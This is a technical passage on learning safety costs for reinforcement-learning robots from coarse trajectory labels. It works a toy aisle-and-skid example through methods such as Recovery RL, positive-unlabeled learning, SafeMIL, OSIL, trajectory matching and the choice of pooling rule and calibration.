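A high predicted risk can also trigger recovery instead of a penalty. *Recovery RL* trains a task policy, which maximizes reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy, which is trained to reduce the risk of a violation. A separate network, the *safety critic*, estimates the discounted probability that a violation will follow a given action. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

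With accurate violation labels and no discounting, the critic would handle the skid correctly. The old policy's risk at K is 1 without braking and 0.6 with braking. If the threshold is 0.3, both risks exceed it, so the recovery policy takes over and brakes, the lower-risk action. At B the risk is 0 for holding the brake and 1 for releasing it, so the recovery policy holds the brake. The task policy can still use the aisle, since driving through it at a sensible speed has a risk of 0.

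The critic's estimates also change as the robot improves. For each recorded step, the training target depends on the risk of the action the *current* policy would take next. Once the robot has learned to brake, the critic therefore assigns a lower risk to an old record of it driving too fast into a skid, even if the robot doesn't repeat the mistake. A copied label from the same run would still mark the aisle as unsafe.

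In six simulated tasks, *Recovery RL* improved the ratio of completed tasks to violations by a factor of 2 to 20 over the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to move its tip around obstacles, the factor was 3. Most competing methods used the same pretrained safety critic but combined its estimates with the reward to train a single policy. The advantage therefore came largely from how *Recovery RL* used the risk estimates.

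The comparison between *Recovery RL* and competing methods is better evidence about safety than about caution, because the competing methods often completed about as many tasks but violated the constraints much more often. When *Recovery RL* did violate a constraint, the recovery policy was usually already in control, so detecting the risk was not always enough to prevent the violation. In a task that required lifting one block without toppling others, recovery worked much better when the robot planned with a learned model of its environment than when it learned the recovery actions directly.

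The method does not solve the problem of coarse labels, because its critic trains on a record of whether each state violated the constraint. In the block-lifting task, that record included 20,000 steps collected before the main training, though 1,000 were enough for good performance. If copied labels replaced the record, B would count as a violation. The critic treats the first violation as the end of the episode, so braking and not braking would both have a risk of 1, and the recovery policy would have no basis for choosing the brake.

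## Safe trajectories as contrast and as a source of negatives

A safe label shows that every state in its trajectory is safe, so safe trajectories are the obvious source of evidence against the costs learned for the aisle N, the skid K and braking B. A designer can add more safe trajectories to the training data, train the cost model to give unsafe trajectories a higher total cost than safe ones, or match each unsafe trajectory with a safe one that began the same way. In the aisle example, these three methods produce quite different costs for the same states.

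### Adding safe trajectories

Suppose the robot makes another 60 trips through the aisle at a sensible speed (S-N-G), and the cost model again copies each run's label to its states. These trips add safe visits to N but none to K or B. If the robot also makes 20 successful recoveries (S-N-K-B-G), N, K and B all gain safe visits.

| Training data | p_safe of N | p_safe of K | p_safe of B |
|---|---|---|---|
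| The original 100 runs | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| With 60 sensible trips | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| With 60 sensible trips and 20 recoveries | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Under RLSF's cutoff of 1/2, the sensible trips remove the cost from the aisle but don't affect braking. The recoveries remove the cost from braking, but K still has 28 safe visits against 40 unsafe ones and needs 12 more recoveries. A *negative*, a training example of a state taken to be safe, helps only if it comes from a state in dispute. A skid that ends well is a *hard negative*, which is a negative that closely resembles the dangerous examples. The robot that produced the original runs recovers from only one skid in six, so the extra recoveries have to come from a better driver, such as a person or a policy trained in simulation.

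Giving the existing safe visits more weight requires no new runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a safety critic that trains on two stores of experience, one for safe transitions and one for transitions that contain a violation or lead to one. Training draws from the two stores in a fixed ratio, so it still includes violations after they become rare. In the aisle, drawing safe visits five times as often as unsafe ones would remove the costs from N, K and B. This is equivalent to lowering the cutoff from 1/2 to 1/6, so X would lose its cost too if the evaluator missed 7 of the 40 crashes.

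One recovery can be enough to show that a state is innocent if the learner stops weighing safe visits against unsafe ones. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) calls a state safe if some policy can bring the system from there to its target without a violation, which is close to the definition of an innocent state. Every state in a successful run qualifies, because the run reached the target from there. States in failed runs could be safe or unsafe, so the learner discards those that lie among the successful states, then trains a classifier to separate the successful states from the remaining states from failed runs.

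To check whether a state x lies among successful ones, the learner finds all successful states within a distance ρ of x and forms their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. If x is inside the hull, the learner discards it. Cao and colleagues prove that a state discarded this way is at most ρ outside the safe set, and that it is in the safe set if that set is convex around x. In the aisle, where states are separate points, the rule discards S, N, K and B from the 40 crashes and leaves X as the only unsafe example. But the rule relies heavily on the safe labels, since one crash wrongly labeled a success would make it discard X too.

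The choice of ρ matters where the safe set has an inward corner, because a hull drawn across the corner covers unsafe states. In an artificial example with a sharp inward corner, the filter wrongly discarded states near the corner, but fewer of them when ρ was smaller. If ρ is too small, however, the learner finds too few neighbors and leaves innocent states in the unsafe class. Cao and colleagues suggest reducing ρ as successful runs accumulate.

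They tested the method on a simulated race car that steers from a camera image and velocity readings. The policy imitates an expert, with a penalty on actions whose predicted next state the classifier rates as unsafe. After about 80 training epochs it completed 50 laps in a row, while a policy trained without the penalty never exceeded 10. Its average lap took 5.67 seconds against the expert's 4.81, and it kept a safe distance from the walls. No version kept the discarded states in the unsafe class, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of discarding them from the effect of the penalty as a whole. Remaining over-penalization could explain the slower laps, but so could the policy's lack of the full state information that the expert had.

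### Leaving suspect states unlabeled

*Positive-unlabeled learning* is a more general way to avoid labeling innocent states unsafe. The learner has examples known to belong to one class and an unlabeled mixture of both classes. In work on safety constraints, the known examples are safe states, and states from suspect trajectories go into the mixture. The safe states are called "positive" in this literature, the reverse of the usage in multi-instance learning.

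*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) trains a classifier to tell labeled states from unlabeled ones and then moves its threshold. The standard argument for moving it depends on every visit to a safe state having the same probability κ of being labeled. Under that assumption, an ideal classifier's score for a state is κ times the probability that the state is safe, so the threshold should be κ/2 instead of 1/2.

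If the 60 safe runs in the aisle example are labeled and the 40 crashes are unlabeled, the scores equal the values of p_safe under label copying. Of the 328 visits to innocent states, 196 are in safe runs, so κ is about 0.60 and the threshold is 0.30. N and B now pass, but K still fails with a score of 0.17. When the 60 sensible trips and 20 recoveries are added, the threshold is 0.39 and K passes with 0.41.

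The assumption behind κ is false here, because the labeled share of visits is 100% on the long way and 17% in the skid. Innocent states near the danger have the fewest labels because of crashes, so a single correction for all states is too small for K. A designer would also have to estimate κ without knowing which unlabeled visits were innocent.

In the constraint papers, the unlabeled trajectories come from a policy that the learner trains to earn reward. *Learning Constraint Network* keeps only those with high reward, because an expert who passed up the extra reward was probably obeying a constraint. The learner can also reuse trajectories from earlier rounds, since leaving a state unlabeled is never an error. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) replaces the moved threshold with a two-step procedure.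 Such methods first pick the unlabeled states least like the labeled ones, then train a classifier on those and the labeled examples. In the aisle, with recoveries among the labeled runs, the first step would pick only X.

### Ranking trajectories by total cost

Ranking avoids labels on states altogether, because it constrains only the total cost of a trajectory. In SafeMIL, Burnwal and colleagues draw one bag of M trajectories from the unsafe set and one from the unlabeled mixture, and give each bag the score

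score = (1/M) Σ_τ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t),

which is the average discounted cost of its trajectories. The learned cost c lies between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes

−log[exp(score_unsafe) / (exp(score_unsafe) + exp(score_unlabeled))].

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns two scores into the probability that one side wins a comparison, and here the unsafe bag should win.

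The method compares bags of trajectories because a single unlabeled trajectory may itself be unsafe. If a share α of the unlabeled set is safe, a bag of M unlabeled trajectories contains at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − α)^M. By Theorem 1, this is also the probability that the unsafe bag has the higher true score, provided that all unsafe trajectories have similar costs. With α = 0.6, a comparison of single trajectories is right 60% of the time, and a comparison of bags of five is right about 99% of the time. If the unsafe trajectories have very different costs, the ranking can reverse. For example, if safe trajectories cost 0, labeled unsafe ones cost 1, and unsafe ones in the unlabeled set cost 5, the unlabeled average is 2, so the unlabeled set ranks as less safe than the labeled unsafe set.

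Even a correct ranking of bags does not settle which states should have a cost. Let f_unsafe(s), f_safe(s) and f_unlabeled(s) be the average number of visits to state s per trajectory in each group. Ignoring discounting, and with all costs near zero at the start of training, a training step raises the cost of s in proportion to f_unsafe(s) − f_unlabeled(s). If the unsafe trajectories in the unlabeled set resemble the labeled ones, then

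f_unsafe − f_unlabeled = f_unsafe − [α f_safe + (1 − α) f_unsafe] = α(f_unsafe − f_safe).

Unsafe trajectories in the unlabeled set therefore weaken the signal without changing its sign. The cost rises for any state that unsafe trajectories visit more often than safe ones.

| State | Visits per unsafe run | Visits per safe run, original data | Visits per safe run, after both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
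| S | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| N | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| K | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| X | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With ranking, the start S cancels however many of the runs are unsafe, whereas label copying puts a cost on S as soon as more than half the runs crash. This is an advantage of ranking, but it still raises the costs of N, K and B, even after the additions that cleared N and B under copying. Ranking compares visits per run, so N's difference would disappear only if every safe run used the aisle. Adding the 60 sensible trips without the recoveries would increase B's difference from 0.17 to 0.23, because recoveries would then be a smaller share of the safe runs.

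With large bags, training also ends here. Every bag's score is close to its group's average, so the loss is lowest when each state with a positive difference has a cost of 1 and each with a negative difference has a cost of 0, which gives N, K and B the same cost as the crash.

Comparing single trajectories penalizes B less. As training continues, weight shifts from comparisons the model already gets right by a wide margin to close ones. One close comparison is between a crash without braking (S-N-K-X) and a recovery (S-N-K-B-G), where lowering B's cost improves the ranking. For the aisle data, with costs limited to between 0 and 1, the best fit to single comparisons gives N, K and X a cost of 1 and B a cost of 0.

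SafeMIL then trains its policy to imitate the unlabeled trajectories, weighting each by exp(−C/β), where C is the trajectory's total learned cost and β = 0.5. Under the large-bag costs, a recovery and a crash without braking both have a total cost of 3, so each gets a weight of about 0.0025. A robot that imitated the original 100 runs with these weights would brake in 26% of its skids, compared with 42% in the data and 72% if the weights used the true costs. It would still rarely crash, because it would take the long way in 91% of its runs and almost never skid.

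### Results for SafeMIL and OSIL

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six tasks from DSRL, a public collection of recorded trajectories for safe reinforcement learning, using 50 unsafe and 200 unlabeled trajectories per task. They report how much each policy's cost per episode exceeds that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs.

| Task | SafeMIL, cost above reference | Best competitor, cost above reference |
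|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-Velocity | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Swimmer-Velocity | 10.2 | 60.4 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.9 | 25.7 |
| Point-Goal1 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Point-Circle2 | 39.2 | 4.8 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.3 | −15.4 |

SafeMIL did clearly better on the three tasks with a speed limit. In Point-Circle2 it did worse than T-REX-WBC, which ranks single stretches of trajectory instead of bags, though T-REX-WBC also had a slightly lower return. The two methods weight the trajectories differently when training the policy, so the result does not isolate the effect of using bags.

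The data suited the theorem because the safe and unsafe trajectories were well separated in cost. All the unsafe trajectories came from the highest-cost quarter of the collection and all the safe ones from the lowest-cost quarter, so the experiments had no borderline cases.

Another competitor, DWBC-NU, trains a classifier on labeled unsafe steps and unlabeled steps, with a correction for the unsafe share of the unlabeled set. If that share is right, the classifier's best output for a state is 1 − p_safe, the same estimate as label copying. DWBC-NU had higher costs than SafeMIL on five of the six tasks. So ranking seems to work better than copying on these tasks, although none of the measurements show how much cost either method assigned to innocent states.

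SafeMIL saves computation by training on random stretches of 5 or 10 steps instead of whole trajectories. A stretch from an unsafe trajectory may contain nothing unsafe, and Burnwal and colleagues rely on large bags to average out such errors. In Swimmer-Velocity, with bags of 128, the policy was about as safe with stretches of one step as with stretches of ten. A bag of one-step stretches contains only separate steps, so the model can learn only from how often each kind of step occurs, as in the derivation above. Larger bags made the policy safer in Swimmer-Velocity, but bags of 1 and 8 did marginally better in Point-Goal1.

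*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), a second method by the same team, allows the unlabeled trajectories to have any level of cost. It ranks single five-step stretches with the Bradley-Terry loss and adds a *contrastive loss*. An encoder network turns each state-action pair into a unit-length vector, and a linear layer turns the vector into a cost. The contrastive loss makes vectors from the same stretch similar and vectors from different stretches dissimilar, regardless of whether the stretches are safe or unsafe.

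Neighboring steps therefore tend to get similar costs, so the steps leading up to a violation could get high costs too. In the aisle, a skid occurs in the same stretch as a crash in 40 of 48 cases. Yet when Burnwal and colleagues removed the contrastive loss, the policies' costs rose on every task except Swimmer-Velocity, and overall returns did not improve. The policy also learns by imitating high-reward trajectories, which may have limited the effect of any excess cost on returns.

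A more direct test replaced OSIL's learned cost with the true one. On the three speed-limit tasks, the two costs led to nearly identical performance. In Point-Circle2, the true cost gave better results. In Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1, the learned cost produced low-cost policies that earned less reward than policies trained with the true cost, which is the effect over-penalization would have. In both tasks an agent moves among small hazards, and RLSF's cost model also overestimated most in a task of this type. OSIL's predictions of a trajectory's total cost only partly matched the true totals in these two tasks.

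The unsafe set also has to cover the behavior to avoid. OSIL's policies became less safe when Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of unsafe trajectories in Point-Circle2 from 50 to 5, and when they replaced some of the unsafe trajectories with unlabeled ones. With 20% replaced, OSIL still did better than the other methods. When the unsafe trajectories had low rewards and high costs, no method learned a safe policy in either task tested. An agent can get a low reward by standing still, circling or driving the wrong way, and a small set of such failures contains few examples of each.

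### Contrast without a cost model

The contrast between good and bad trajectories can also train the policy directly. Hoang and colleagues' method imitates good trajectories and avoids bad ones. The ideal policy they describe never produces a bad trajectory and keeps the good ones in their original proportions. In the aisle, a robot with this policy would take the long way half the time and skid in 13% of its runs, recovering every time. Hoang and colleagues also prove that training on bad trajectories alone does not guarantee a higher reward, because a policy can avoid them all and still perform poorly.

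Their working algorithm compares how often state-action pairs occur in the two sets, so it has the same problem as ranking. Braking in a skid occurs 0.13 times per safe run and 0.30 times per unsafe run, so the comparison counts against braking. Later methods also compare such frequencies. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) trains the policy to differ as much as possible from undesirable demonstrations, with the help of unlabeled data. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) combines expert and undesirable demonstrations in one objective and proves that it is convex, and so easier to optimize, when the expert data outweigh the undesirable data.

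### Matching trajectories that share a beginning

Ranking puts a cost on the skid because it compares crashes with safe runs that never skidded. If the learner instead compares a crash only with a recovery from the same skid, the shared states cancel:

C(S-N-K-X) − C(S-N-K-B-G) = c(X) − c(B) − c(G).

Training on this pair raises the cost of X and lowers the costs of B and G. The costs of S, N and K do not change, so they should start near zero. If the same crash is instead paired with a sensible trip (S-N-G), only S and N cancel, and the cost of K rises. The best partner for a crash is the safe run that shares the longest beginning with it. Each recovery can be paired with several crashes, so the eight in the original data are enough for all 40.

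If the cost model also takes actions as inputs, the first difference in each pair is the action that decided the outcome. For the 28 robots that did not brake, the difference is whether the robot brakes in the skid. For the 12 that released the brake, it is whether the robot keeps holding it.

The constraint-learning method of Chou and colleagues similarly compares a safe demonstration with trajectories that have the same start and goal but that it infers to be unsafe. In their grid example, comparisons with just one demonstration reduce the number of possible sets of unsafe cells from 262,144 to 11,648.

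Recorded trajectories in continuous environments rarely pass through exactly the same state. A simulator can return to a saved state and try another action, but the new trajectory still needs a correct label. iDBF, one of the methods Yang and Sibai compared, applies other actions at each state the expert visited and assumes the results are unsafe. In their pendulum test, the expert's states were close together, so many of the supposedly unsafe examples were next to safe states and were mislabeled.

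Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, label a changed trajectory unsafe only if it is predicted to earn more reward than the expert's. They take a short window from an expert demonstration, add random changes to the actions and predict the outcome with a learned model of the environment. They also run the expert's own actions through the model from the same starting state, then compare the two rewards, including the estimated value of each final state. If the expert earns the most reward possible without violating the constraint, a version that earns more must violate it in at least one step (Lemma 1).

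The loss trains the *average* constraint value over the window to exceed a margin, which pushes up the value of every step equally. This is a mild form of label copying, limited to a short window. Another term in the loss keeps the constraint values of the expert's states at or below zero, which protects the shared starting state. Zhang and colleagues defend the average by reporting that a large share of the states in the selected windows were unsafe.

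In four simulated mazes, the overlap between learned and true unsafe regions (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also had access to data from possibly unsafe policies. For every method, Zhang and colleagues flagged the 15% of the maze with the highest scores, so the comparison tests where each method places the unsafe region but not how large it would make it. In five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the new method's constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. Their returns were higher in two tasks and lower in the other three.

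The test detects only violations that increase reward. In the aisle, a crash earns less reward than reaching the goal, so the method would discard every crash it generated. The method is therefore better suited to constraints that block a shortcut than to constraints that forbid accidents.

*CounterScene* (2026) turns safe recorded traffic scenes into dangerous ones to test driving systems. It finds the single behavior that keeps a scene safe, such as one vehicle yielding at an intersection, then uses a generative model to change that behavior just enough to make the scene dangerous. Each original and its altered version would also form a matched pair for training a cost model. However, because the change affects another road user's behavior, these pairs would be more useful for learning which traffic situations are dangerous than for learning which of the agent's own actions are.

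### The safe part of an unsafe trajectory

An unsafe trajectory contains safe states of its own, and they are the ones most in need of negatives. If the time of the first violation is known, the learner can cut the trajectory just before it and treat the beginning as safe. In the aisle, the 40 crashes then supply 40 safe visits each to S, N and K and 12 to B. If the learner adds these while keeping all the copied labels, p_safe becomes

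(d_g + d_b) / (d_g + 2d_b),

where d_g and d_b are the original visits in safe and unsafe runs. This is never below 1/2, and it comes to 0.64 for N, 0.55 for K and 0.63 for B. All three lose their costs. If the learner also removes the copied labels from the beginnings, all three values rise to 1.

The evaluator has to supply the time of the violation. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person marks it by stopping the robot. The mark falls before the violation if the person stops the robot early, or if the designer later moves the mark back several steps. Low and colleagues use labels that accept or reject prefixes, which can also identify a safe beginning if a single unsafe step is enough for rejection.

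The formula treats every precursor as safe, including doomed states, where a collision is already unavoidable. This is technically correct for a cost model, since the true cost of a doomed state is zero. But the last moments before a collision look much like the collision itself, so a neural network that learns a low cost for them may lower the cost of the collision too. For a classifier that has to decide whether a collision can still be avoided, labeling a doomed state safe is an error. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024) acknowledges this problem in its own data. It labels the five video frames before each collision as safe states in which the driver took unsafe actions, although the car may already have been too close to avoid the collision.

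Data collected by careful operators can have the same flaw. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes people who teleoperate a robot and stop recording when a collision is imminent. The dataset contains only safe trajectories, but some may end in states from which the robot could no longer avoid a collision.

A safety margin before the violation keeps doomed states out of the negatives. For the braking car described earlier, excluding the last 34 states is enough. In the aisle, even a one-state margin excludes K in the 28 crashes without braking and B in the other 12. If the excluded states keep their copied unsafe labels, K has a p_safe of 0.42 and B of 0.40, and both have a cost again. If the learner leaves them unlabeled, both p_safe values are 1, because every remaining label on K and B is safe. B's remaining labels all come from the eight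 recoveries.

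## Pooling and calibrating per-state predictions

Cutting each crash trajectory just before the violation keeps the aisle N, the skid K and braking B from being penalized, but someone has to record when the violation happened. With only one label per trajectory, a cost model needs a *pooling* rule that combines its per-state predictions into one that can be compared with the label during training. The choice of rule affects which states get a cost. A designer then has to set the threshold of predicted safety below which a state gets a cost.

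Below, c_t is the model's probability that the state at step t is unsafe, and C is the pooled probability that the trajectory is unsafe.

### Calibration for states and for trajectories

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. A cost model can be calibrated for states, so that 90% of the visits it rates 90% safe are to safe states, or for trajectories, so that 90% of the trajectories it rates 90% safe are safe. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) describes the usual measure, the *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

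Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. Suppose every trajectory has 1,000 states, and that one trajectory in 100 is entirely unsafe while the other 99 are entirely safe. A model that rates every state 99% safe is calibrated for states. But multiplying its predictions gives every trajectory the 0.00004 chance of being safe calculated earlier, even though 99% of trajectories are safe. Each state would need a rating of 99.93% for that chance to reach one half. The product is wrong because multiplying treats the states as independent, and here the states in a trajectory are either all safe or all unsafe.

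The reverse failure appeared in the 92 aisle runs without recoveries. A model that treated only K as unsafe was perfectly calibrated for trajectories but wrong about every visit to K and X.

A model can be well calibrated on states without distinguishing safe states from unsafe ones. In the full aisle data, 328 of the 368 state visits are to safe states, so a model that rates every state 89% safe, including the crash, has a calibration error of zero. Multiplying its predictions across a run gives a 71% chance that a run of three states is safe, 63% for four and 56% for five, while the actual shares of safe runs are 100%, 0% and 40%. The calibration error for trajectories is therefore 0.36. A designer could remove this error by replacing each product with the actual share, but that would not change any state's cost, so innocent states would still be over-penalized.

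The p_safe values from label copying are calibrated too, but for the old policy's risk and not for whether a state is itself safe.

### The gradient each rule sends to each state

For an unsafe trajectory the usual loss is −log C, and a training step raises each c_t in proportion to the gradient ∂C/∂c_t. For a safe trajectory the loss is −log(1 − C), and the step lowers each c_t in proportion to the same gradient. The last four columns show ∂C/∂c_t for a crash without braking (S-N-K-X) when a partly trained model gives the four states costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6.

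| Pooling rule | C | ∂C/∂c_t | S | N | K | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − Π(1 − c_u) | (1 − C)/(1 − c_t) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Mean | Σc_u / n | 1/n | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | max c_u | 1 for the largest, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear softmax | Σc_u² / Σc_u | (2c_t − C)/Σc_u | −0.19 | −0.05 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Exponential softmax | Σc_u e^{c_u} / Σe^{c_u} | (1 − C + c_t) e^{c_t} / Σe^{c_u} | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

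The sum that SafeMIL uses treats all states alike, as the mean does, apart from the discount factor.

The exact loss that RLSF rejected uses the product rule, which matches how the evaluator labels trajectories. But in long trajectories, many tiny costs can together account for an unsafe label. The gradient then almost vanishes, as described earlier, so training does little to identify the state responsible.

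Wang, Li and Metze (2018) observed this in speech recognition in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* ("noisy-or" is another name for the product rule). They trained networks on labels that listed which of 39 speech sounds occurred in each utterance, but not when. In one utterance of 130 frames, the network trained with the product rule gave a sound that was present a probability of about 0.02 in every frame. Those probabilities pool to 0.93, so the network had in effect fit the label without locating the sound. Its error rate on test recordings was 91.5%, compared with 40.7% for maximum pooling and 14.9% for a network that was also given the order of the sounds.

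Product pooling also penalizes false alarms unusually heavily, because they tend to occur in neighboring frames together. In one case, maximum pooling gave a wrong sound a probability above 0.999 for seven frames, for a loss of about 15.5. Product pooling would have counted all seven frames, for a loss of at least 48. Both effects push predictions down. A cost model would probably miss violations as a result, since a cost of 0.02 per state is far below RLSF's cutoff. In a second experiment, on everyday sounds, lower cutoffs helped only partly. Even with thresholds tuned on the test data, product pooling located sounds less well than maximum pooling tuned the same way.

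**Mean.** Averaging fails in the opposite direction. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) warns that averaging hides a few positive instances among many negative ones. If one state in 1,000 is unsafe, a perfectly accurate cost model gives the trajectory a C of 0.001. To bring C close to 1, training has to raise the predicted cost of nearly every state, including the safe ones.

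In the aisle, the best fit under mean pooling gives N and B a cost of 0.8, K and X a cost of 1, and S, L and G a cost of 0. A cutoff of one half would penalize N, K and B, as label copying does.

The resemblance has an algebraic explanation. If y is 1 for an unsafe trajectory and 0 for a safe one, then

(1/n) Σ(y − c_t)² = (y − C)² + (1/n) Σ(c_t − C)²,

where C is the mean. The left side is the squared error of label copying. The right side is the squared error of mean pooling plus the spread of the costs within the trajectory. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, derive this relationship. Label copying is thus mean pooling with a penalty for telling the states of a trajectory apart, which is exactly what a cost model has to do.

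That penalty can still be useful when data are scarce, because it makes the estimates less variable. Javanmard and colleagues give exact formulas for large linear regressions. With ten examples per feature and random groups of five, copying the group label to each example has lower error than fitting the mean only if the signal-to-noise ratio is below about 1.5. They suggest a weight between 0 and 1 on the penalty. But fitting the mean is unbiased in their setting because their group labels are true averages. A trajectory with one unsafe state in 1,000 has a safety label of 1, while the average over its states is 0.001.

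If the evaluator reported the share of unsafe states, a learner could match more than the average. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) also matches statistics on pairs and larger sets of members of a group. Suppose one of the four states in S-N-K-X is unsafe. Costs of 0.25 on all four match the average, but they imply a 6% chance that any two given states are both unsafe, when the true share of such pairs is zero. Matching both statistics leaves a cost of 1 on one state and 0 on the others. However, this one trajectory doesn't show which state is unsafe, and the coarse labels considered here don't include the count of unsafe states.

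**Maximum.** The maximum fits the any-unsafe-state rule as well as the product does, and long trajectories don't distort it. But each trajectory trains only one state. Suppose K starts with a cost of 0.6, X with 0.5 and the other states with less. K is then the maximum in all 40 crashes and all eight recoveries. The crashes raise its cost and the recoveries lower it, until they balance at 40/48, or 0.83. X is never the maximum, so it gets no gradient and stays at 0.5. K, the skid, therefore ends up with the highest cost, even though putting the whole cost on X would fit all 100 labels. In a neural network that shares features between states, raising K's cost would probably raise X's too, which may help training shift the cost to X.

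**Softmax.** The two softmax rules are weighted averages that give more weight to higher costs. The exponential version gives a state with cost 1 only e times the weight of a state with cost 0. With one unsafe state in 1,000, an accurate cost model would have a C of only 0.0027, hardly better than the mean. The linear version weights each cost by itself, so C would be 1 in the same example.

In an unsafe trajectory, linear softmax raises costs that are above C/2 and lowers those below it. In the table, it lowers the costs of S and N and raises those of K and X, so it stops penalizing the distant precursors but still penalizes the skid. In a safe trajectory, it pulls every cost towards C/2. This temporarily raises the lowest costs, but C shrinks, and all of them should eventually reach zero.

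The generalized mean, (Σc_u^r / n)^{1/r}, is an adjustable alternative. *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) discusses it as a compromise between the maximum, which tends to underestimate the size of objects in images, and the average, which tends to overestimate it. If one state in 1,000 has a predicted cost of 1 and the rest have 0, the generalized mean is 0.001 at r = 1, 0.50 at r = 10 and 0.93 at r = 100.

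With **attention pooling**, the network learns a weight w_t as well as a cost c_t for each state, and the pooled cost is C = Σw_u c_u / Σw_u. The gradient of C is w_t/Σw_u with respect to c_t and (c_t − C)/Σw_u with respect to w_t. In a safe trajectory, training can therefore reduce the loss by moving weight away from a high-cost state without lowering its cost.

This can undo the evidence from the recoveries. Suppose K and X each have a cost of 1, all other states have a cost of 0, and the weights are 10,000 for X, 100 for G and 1 for everything else. A crash then has a C above 0.999, and a recovery has a C of about 0.01. The model fits all 100 labels almost perfectly but still gives the skid the same cost as the crash.

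### Pooling rules on the same recordings

Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, derived all of these gradients except the product's, and tested the same rules. They trained networks on about 50,000 ten-second recordings, each labeled with the vehicle and warning sounds it contained, and checked second by second whether the networks had found the sounds. The F1 score combines precision and recall. All percentages are for the test recordings.

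| Pooling rule | F1, whole recordings | Missed segments | False alarms | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3% | 3,154 | 1,253 | 49.0% |
| Mean | 50.0% | 2,246 | 3,758 | 36.0% |
| Linear softmax | 49.5% | 2,528 | 2,187 | 45.6% |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5% | 2,239 | 3,437 | 38.2% |
| Attention | 49.2% | 2,434 | 3,309 | 36.8% |

The false alarms correspond to innocent states that are assigned a cost. Mean pooling and linear softmax scored half a point apart on whole recordings, but mean pooling produced 72% more false alarms. A designer who tested a cost model only on held-out trajectory labels would not see that difference. Training on two million recordings didn't remove it. Errors in locating sounds came to 102% of the true total for mean pooling and 79% for linear softmax.

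The best pooling rule may depend on how long a violation lasts. *Joint Analysis of Acoustic Scenes and Sound Events with Weakly labeled Data* (2022) found that the maximum suited brief sounds such as cutlery, the mean suited long ones such as a large vehicle, and attention did best overall. By analogy, the maximum would suit violations that last one step, such as a robot brushing an obstacle, and the mean would suit those that last most of an episode, such as a robot exceeding a speed limit. The analogy is loose because sounds rarely have precursors as regular as the skid before a crash.

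### Measured calibration for individual members

Medical imaging is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured calibration for both groups and their members. *SGPMIL* (Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2025) trained models on microscope slides labeled only for whether they contained cancer, then checked the scores of small patches against detailed annotations. One variant had a calibration error of 0.049 for slides and 0.320 for patches. The final version of the paper's own method had errors of 0.021 and 0.051, so a large gap is not inevitable. Some of the patch error may arise because the patch scores were attention weights rescaled to between 0 and 1, which the models were not trained to produce as probabilities.

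Calibration error needs to be read alongside another measure, such as accuracy. On the study's second dataset, an existing method called MixMIL had the lowest patch calibration error, 0.033, but its patch accuracy was 51%, about the level of guessing. It resembles the model that rates every state in the aisle 89% safe.

Larger groups can worsen calibration. *Calibratable Disambiguation Loss for Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning* (2025) divided pathology images into 9, 16 or 25 patches. More patches improved accuracy but could make existing methods less well calibrated, while a loss that accounts for calibration kept calibration error low. *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty separately for groups and their members. The member estimates are still trained on group labels, so they might flag K and X as uncertain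 in the 92 runs but could not determine which one is unsafe.

### Lowering the cutoff

A designer can also keep label copying and lower RLSF's cutoff of 1/2. Because error-free labels give every unsafe state a p_safe of exactly 0, the proof that the learned cost never falls below the true cost holds for any cutoff above 0. In the aisle, lowering the cutoff removes the wrong costs one by one.

| Cutoff | States with a cost | Excess learned cost per run, old policy |
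|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | N, K, B, X | 1.38 |
| 0.42 | K, B, X | 0.68 |
| 0.30 | K, X | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | X | 0 |

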